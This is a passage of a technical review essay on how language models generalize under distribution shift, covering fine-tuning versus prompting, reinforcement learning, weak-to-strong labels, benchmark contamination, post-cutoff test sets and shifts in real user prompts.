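A prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11, while an even three-way split has the maximum of 1.10. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder group from 59.6 to 61.1. In a repeat with 20 runs instead of five, the gain shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9 but was statistically significant. Both gains recover less than a third of the loss from fine-tuning.

Picking examples the model had misclassified didn't help, probably because many of them had wrong labels. One of the researchers checked 50 examples chosen by each method and disagreed with the labels of 54% of the misclassified examples, 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of ordinary SNLI examples.

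They also had the models write new training examples. Short, simple examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the five easier OOD sets from 79.6 to 83.3, slightly above its prompted score of 83.0, but lowered its average on the harder group. For longer examples, they asked for a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it, and kept an example only if eight separate predictions of its label agreed. The longer examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder group by 1.3 points and Gemini's by 2.8, about a quarter of what each had lost. Cohere's Command R scored 1.2 points lower after training on examples written by GPT-4o-mini.

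### When both methods get the same examples

Other researchers have found that fine-tuning generalizes as well as prompting or better. Stacey and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mosbach and colleagues, in which larger models did better OOD after fine-tuning on 16 examples than with the same number in the prompt. Stacey and colleagues instead compare fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with prompting with three worked examples. Equal numbers are better for comparing the two ways of learning, but the unequal comparison is closer to the choice facing a developer with a large labelled dataset.

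Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, ran the most controlled equal comparison. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings from an artificial language, whose random rules produce sequences of symbols such as digits. The models could not have seen the test in pretraining. Each model either trained on the strings for up to 50 passes or got them in its prompt, repeated up to 16 times, and they used the best result for each method. The test measured the extent to which a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a few symbols changed.

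Fine-tuning usually beat prompting when the test strings came from the same artificial language as the examples. When they came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on languages close to the original. On MNLI, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized better. They attribute earlier disagreements to unequal numbers of examples, different model sizes and fine-tuning that stopped too early, and they make the same criticism of the question-answering study by Awadalla and colleagues. The artificial languages have no meaning, so experiments on them don't test what happens when a model already knows the task from pretraining and fine-tuning overrides part of that knowledge.

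Fine-tuning can preserve or improve OOD accuracy. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 under several kinds of shift. Its fine-tuning recipe raised the smaller model's average accuracy on shifted data from 57.5% to 64.2% and left the larger one's unchanged at about 80%. The recipe includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions, which may have kept the larger model from losing accuracy. On Banking77, where the model must choose among many possible customer requests, the smaller model improved only slightly, from 18.4% to 19.2%.

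The recipe improved calibration more reliably than accuracy. On shifted data, expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, fell from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. This was partly due to a separate adjustment to the models' confidence after training.

These two Qwen3 models have only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. No published study seems to compare prompted and fine-tuned versions of the leading models of late 2026 on shifted text. Those models probably score higher with prompting alone, so fine-tuning would have less room to raise their scores and more room to lower them, but this is a guess from older models.

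Fine-tuned models can also fail when the text is familiar but the task is new. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. This partly improved performance on unseen tasks in related domains, but the models could fail to follow a completely new classification prompt if the texts came from a familiar domain. This is a form of concept shift in which the prompt gives the new labeling rule. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training data reduced the problem.

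### Reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce provided answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log π(y* | x) over the provided answers y*, where π(y* | x) is the probability the model assigns to y* given the input x. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward r(x, y) over answers y that the model generates.

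*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, each with a text and a visual version. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled new rules and visual conditions, while supervised ones mostly didn't. However, the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, which it needed to produce answers in a stable format. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites a similar result on medical multiple-choice questions, where reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 8 points on OOD data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also keeps models from copying frequent combinations in the training data when they need to produce new ones.

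*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. It points out that earlier studies often trained the supervised models only briefly, used answers of uneven quality, or started from small or early models. For models that handle both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) found that removing hard examples let supervised fine-tuning overtake reinforcement learning on OOD data.

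Stacey and colleagues got their gains by adding hard examples, so the two results seem to conflict. But the studies use different tasks and measures of difficulty, and hard examples include both useful and mislabelled ones, so removing them all could help in one dataset and hurt in another. None of this work repeats the SNLI experiment with reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning would have preserved GPT-4o-mini's OOD accuracy.

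### Labels from a weaker model

A shift can also affect whoever labels the training data. Weak-to-strong training uses a small model's predictions as labels for a larger one, to imitate people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained the small model on one distribution and had it label data from another. They measured the share of the possible gain that the large model achieved:

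performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with true labels − weak model)

A value of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones, and a negative value means the strong model did worse than its supervisor. Values were negative on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, but ordinary weak-to-strong training didn't produce a negative value in any of the paper's five text experiments.

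| Labels → test | Weak → strong model | Weak | Strong, weak labels | Strong, RAVEN | Strong, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, new reviewers | Llama 1B → 8B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 66.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | Qwen 0.5B → 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| Indian → US medical exams | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron 7B | 25.7 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
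| Indian → US medical exams | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron 70B | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 36.4 |

Jeon and colleagues' own method, RAVEN, uses three weak models that differ only in their random starting points. The strong model first trains on examples where all three agree, then learns how much weight to give each of them as it continues training. On the Amazon reviews, RAVEN raised the share of the gap recovered from 11% to 75% for Llama and from 30% to 86% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but only from 50% to 54% for the largest Qwen.

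Without a shift, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered 31% of the gap for Llama and 53% for the smaller Qwen pair, so the shift to new reviewers made weak labels less useful. These percentages exaggerate small differences, because true labels would have added only about 4 points with the shift and less than 2 without it. The shift is also mild and lowered the weak models' scores by less than 2 points. The medical exams are a bigger shift, but the weak model scored only 25.7% on them, about the same as random guessing on questions with four options. Its labels therefore taught the strong model little, and even RAVEN recovered only 19% of the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model.

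## Whether public test sets are still new to models trained on the web

Most benchmark test sets have been on the public web for years. Developers of the leading models don't publish their pretraining data, and the public collections are too big for anyone to read. Yuan and colleagues could confirm only a shift in time for large language models, so it is unclear whether any of BOSS's 15 OOD datasets was new to these models.

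Exposure to test data distorts drops in a simple way. If it adds g_ID points to a model's ID score and g_OOD points to its OOD score, then

measured drop = true drop + g_ID − g_OOD

If exposure to the test data adds 10 points to a model's OOD score and none to its in-distribution score, a true drop of 15 points will look like a drop of only 5.

### Searching a model's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate is a training item from which a model can learn enough to solve a test item, even if the two share no wording. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contain a differently written function that does the same job.

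The search covered all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, the researchers used embeddings to find the most similar training items, then used one of Google's Gemini models to check whether each was a semantic duplicate. They rechecked the positive results with a stronger Gemini model. Among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset, they found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

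The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate. But false alarms could inflate the figures. In 190 pairs they labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even if the second check reduced that to 1%, a problem with no duplicates would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm in 100 matches, assuming independent errors. The MBPP result is safe because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces result is less certain. A more cautious figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

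Contamination also varied between benchmarks. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, but it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

Standard filters would have missed most of the semantic duplicates, because most such filters look for shared strings of text. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared 50-character strings. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

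### What practice on a benchmark does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting three benchmarks in half and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Practised half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
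| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | n/a | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Regenerated equivalents | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | n/a | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | n/a | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

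Training on half of the MuSR benchmark raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Training on similar items that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to a benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks.

The gain on MuSR's other half is convincing, but the evidence that it doesn't carry over to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the control may have been too hard to show a real improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best-matched control because it tests programming, as MBPP does. The equivalents raised accuracy on HumanEval by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2 points on MBPP's other half. The researchers recommend controls that come from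 the same domain and on which the model already scores well above chance.

They also tested an amount of duplication meant to be realistic. The MBPP search suggested that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, so they took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without the equivalents. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained without equivalents got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. Ten passes also exposed each model to equivalents of each of the 125 problems 40 times, so the amount of duplication may be higher than it looks.

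Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of exposure to test answers with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four values to insert into a program. Only one value makes the program work, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh trained two versions of each model, one with the answers to half of the tasks and the other with the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has a score from a version that saw its answer and a score from one that didn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain a gap between the two scores.

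Unexposed models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing, and exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points. The gain averaged 6.3 points on both the original tasks and paraphrases, and 4.1 on versions with a restructured database or programming interface. Its size depends on how strongly Singh trained the models, so it can't be used to estimate the gain in commercial ones. But the gain persisted on paraphrases, which means that rewording a test doesn't necessarily remove the benefit of having seen it.

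A test set can stop being out of distribution even if none of its items leaked, because the training data contain enough similar material. This makes it harder to interpret both differences between models and drops in a model's score from in-distribution to out-of-distribution tests. When prompted models score higher on other question-answering datasets than the linear trend with SQuAD scores predicts, one possible reason is that they saw more data resembling those datasets in pretraining.

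Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may not need OOD generalization if they can bring every common task into the training data. This is reasonable for a user whose task is common. But training on every common task makes a high score on a public benchmark weak evidence of how a model will perform on an uncommon one, which is what most people want an OOD score for.

### The same problem with images

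ImageNet-C, for years the standard OOD test for image classifiers, adds blur, noise and similar corruptions to photos. These corruptions were out of distribution for models trained only on ImageNet's clean photos. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that they no longer are for models trained on LAION, a huge collection of web images, because the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures.

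Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much such exposure matters. They separated natural photos in LAION from renditions such as drawings and trained models on only one kind. Examples from the test domain explained a significant part of the apparent robustness of CLIP, a model trained on web images. When they mixed the two kinds, adding relatively few renditions to a large set of photos gave good performance on renditions. A small amount of a domain in a web-sized dataset may therefore be enough to make a test of that domain much easier.

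LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with six artificial ones, such as rebuilding a photo from tiny pictures or covering it with stickers. Li and colleagues give evidence that these are further from LAION than ImageNet-C's are. They searched LAION and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models also scored lower on LAION-C, and a standard distance between image features was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The feature distance is better evidence than the scores, which could be lower just because LAION-C is harder.

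To check that the distorted photos were still recognizable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on other photos with the same distortions. The model had scored 99.8% on undistorted photos, so the results can be split into source and target drops.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 42.8 |
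| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 54.6 | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 35.4 | 25.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 11.6 | 9.6 |

The average target drop is 30 points, compared with a source drop of 43, so destroyed information does not explain most of the loss. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model learned cues that people don't use, so the target drop may overstate the loss of robustness. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best of these people on most distortions, which suggests that some models really have become more robust.

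Text has no obvious equivalent of a sticker mosaic. Artificial languages are certain to be new to a model, but they are very different from anything a user would write. Most researchers have instead tried to make realistic text that the model hasn't seen.

### Generating new versions of old problems

In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 530 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 198 difficult science questions. For each one, language models wrote a version in a new setting, and other language models checked every step. One AIME problem is to find the product of x and y from an equation. In the new version, x and y are the growth rates of two plant species, but the equation is the same. Three further versions add typos or irrelevant text. None of the changes should affect the answer.

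Across 16 models, the average score on the 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 fell from 42.5% on the original problems to 35.2% on altered versions. On the 30 problems from 2024, it fell from 27.5% to 25.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had seen the older problems. Of the 12 models that solved any original 2024 problem, 11 had a larger relative fall on the older problems.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scoring rule makes the drops hard to interpret. The OOD score for a problem is

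½ × (lowest score on the three altered versions + score on the new setting)

so a model gets full credit only if it solves all four. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time, whatever the version, and its attempts are independent. It will solve all three altered versions 34% of the time, and its expected OOD score will be (34 + 70) / 2 = 52%. A quarter of the score disappears even though none of the changes made the problem harder. Each model had one attempt per version, at a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of this probably happened. The effect is largest for problems that a model solves only sometimes, and nobody knows how common those are in each set. The 2024 results also rest on very little data, since an average fall of 1.7 points is half a problem.

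Three students found that all the new versions of the 2024 problems matched their answers, which is good evidence that those labels are correct. The older problems, where scores fell more, had no such check. Even with no errors in 30 problems, the error rate among the others could be as high as 10%.

The new versions may also not be very distinct from the originals. A model that has memorised the equation could give the right answer whether or not the problem mentions plants, and Singh's results suggest that the benefit of having seen a problem often survives a rewrite. A lower score on generated versions can show that a model depends on the original wording, but a model whose score does not drop may still have been trained on the problem.

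### Text from after the cutoff

Another approach is to test a model on text that did not exist when its developers collected the training data. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) presents this as a way to rule out leakage. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses only biomedical papers that first became public after June 2026, the stated cutoff of the most recent model tested, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers searched for earlier appearances of each paper and excluded 95 candidates that already had preprints. The time between cutoff and publication is longer for models with earlier cutoffs, such as Qwen3.8 27B (September 2025).

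There is good evidence that text from another year is a real shift. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on web text from each year in three large collections. They then calculated

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. This is a target drop measured in loss, so it allows for some years' text being harder to predict. It grew steadily with the number of years between training and testing, and it was larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Some of the shift came from changes in which websites the collections covered, especially in 2017, and not from changes in how people write.

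However, newly published test items can still rely on old information. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines this problem in fact-checking, where a model judges whether a claim is true. Some claims published after models' cutoffs depend only on older facts, such as historical events or established policies. Others combine several old facts in a way that nobody had before. Whether the second kind should count as contamination depends on the purpose of the test, because researchers may want to measure the skill of combining known facts. The paper's evidence is four examples, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

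Scores before and after a cutoff are also hard to compare, because questions from different years may differ in difficulty. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on data from different years. On data from later years, both versions did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about news articles. The news articles are all from 2020 or earlier, so the cutoff can't explain that trend.

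*Test of Time* (2025) found that the wording of questions matters too. The researchers made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's lists of current events, then had a language model reword the questions but not the answer options.

| Model | Change after cutoff, original questions | Change after cutoff, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 |
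| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 |

The models may have remembered the original wording of the older events and lost that advantage when it was reworded. But rewording may also have changed how hard the questions were. Either way, a flat trend after rewording is poor evidence that a model hadn't seen the older material.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, compared tasks from before and after the cutoff at each of three difficulty levels. Neither of the two agents did consistently better on the earlier tasks, but with only 40 tasks split into six groups, the comparison could easily have missed an effect. On easy tasks, the o4-mini agent scored 64.6 before the cutoff and 42.1 (±21) after it.

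A newer model whose training data cover both periods would help separate difficulty from exposure. If an older model falls from 80% to 70% at its cutoff and the newer one falls from 85% to 80% on the same questions, about 5 points of the older model's fall probably come from harder questions. This assumes that the newer model's training data cover both periods equally well, which may not be true for very recent events.

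### Passages that people have edited

Many question-answering datasets take their passages from Wikipedia, which editors constantly rewrite. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used these edits to test whether models understand unfamiliar versions of a passage less well. They collected edited versions of passages from six datasets and tested eight models whose training data is public. They measured how similar each passage was to the same article in the model's training data and grouped the results into ten levels of similarity.

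Accuracy usually fell as passages became less similar to the training data. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% at the lowest similarity level reported. The trend was weaker on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several passages.

A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far below what guessing would give, probably because of how the questions were chosen. Wu and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer without the passage, which was 48.7% of them for this model on BoolQ. The model's unaided answers to the remaining questions had all been wrong, so it would score zero if it ignored the passages and repeated those answers. Removing the other questions was sensible, because a model could otherwise succeed from memory, but it means that the score mostly reflects how often a passage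 changes the model's answer. The score may also come from very few questions, since one right answer in eight would give 12.5%.

The choice of questions can't easily explain the downward trend, because the same choice applied at every level of similarity. A change in the correct answers might explain it. For most datasets, the researchers checked only that the original answer still appeared in the edited passage, which doesn't guarantee that the passage still supports it. For BoolQ, they removed very short passages. The best evidence that the questions remained answerable comes from doctoral students, who answered samples from four datasets and did not do consistently worse on less familiar passages.

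This design is one of the few that measure distance from the pretraining data directly. Doing so requires open training data, so it excludes the leading models, and the eight models tested have at most 13 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the best models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

### Changes in what users ask

All these tests start from a benchmark. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. They divided its English prompts by date, type of user and region, then fine-tuned three open models on the prompts and responses from each part.

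For every test set, they compared a model trained on prompts from the same source with one trained on other prompts. GPT-4o judged which model's response was better. Like a target drop, this comparison isn't affected by how difficult the test prompts are. In the table, similarity is a MAUVE score, which was 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

| What changes | Similarity | Model trained elsewhere loses | Wins | Ties |
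|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize this as a "73% average loss", which is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. A model can lose most comparisons by giving slightly worse answers each time.

The disadvantage from older training data is small. Excluding ties, the model with older data lost 54% of the time. The two models' training data overlapped because the newer set included the earlier months. Prompts did become longer and more detailed over the period, with more instructions about format.

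The results for users and regions are much harder to explain. Types of user differed slightly less than dates did by the similarity score, yet a model trained on one type almost never won on another. California and Tokyo had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average for dates, but the loss rate was 77%. The measured shift therefore predicts the loss poorly here, as similarity did for BOSS's candidate datasets. Some of the regional difference may be due to language, since one of the published examples from Paris is in French even though the researchers had kept only prompts classified as English.

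The test has no correct answers, so its validity depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and Seegmiller and Preum report no human check. Training prompts from the same users may also include near-copies of test prompts. The researchers removed repeated prompts and kept training and test prompts separate, but they noticed that heavy users often sent variations on one template. It is unclear whether templates are common enough to explain such uniform results. Removing near-copies from the training data and repeating the comparison would show how much of the 87% remains.
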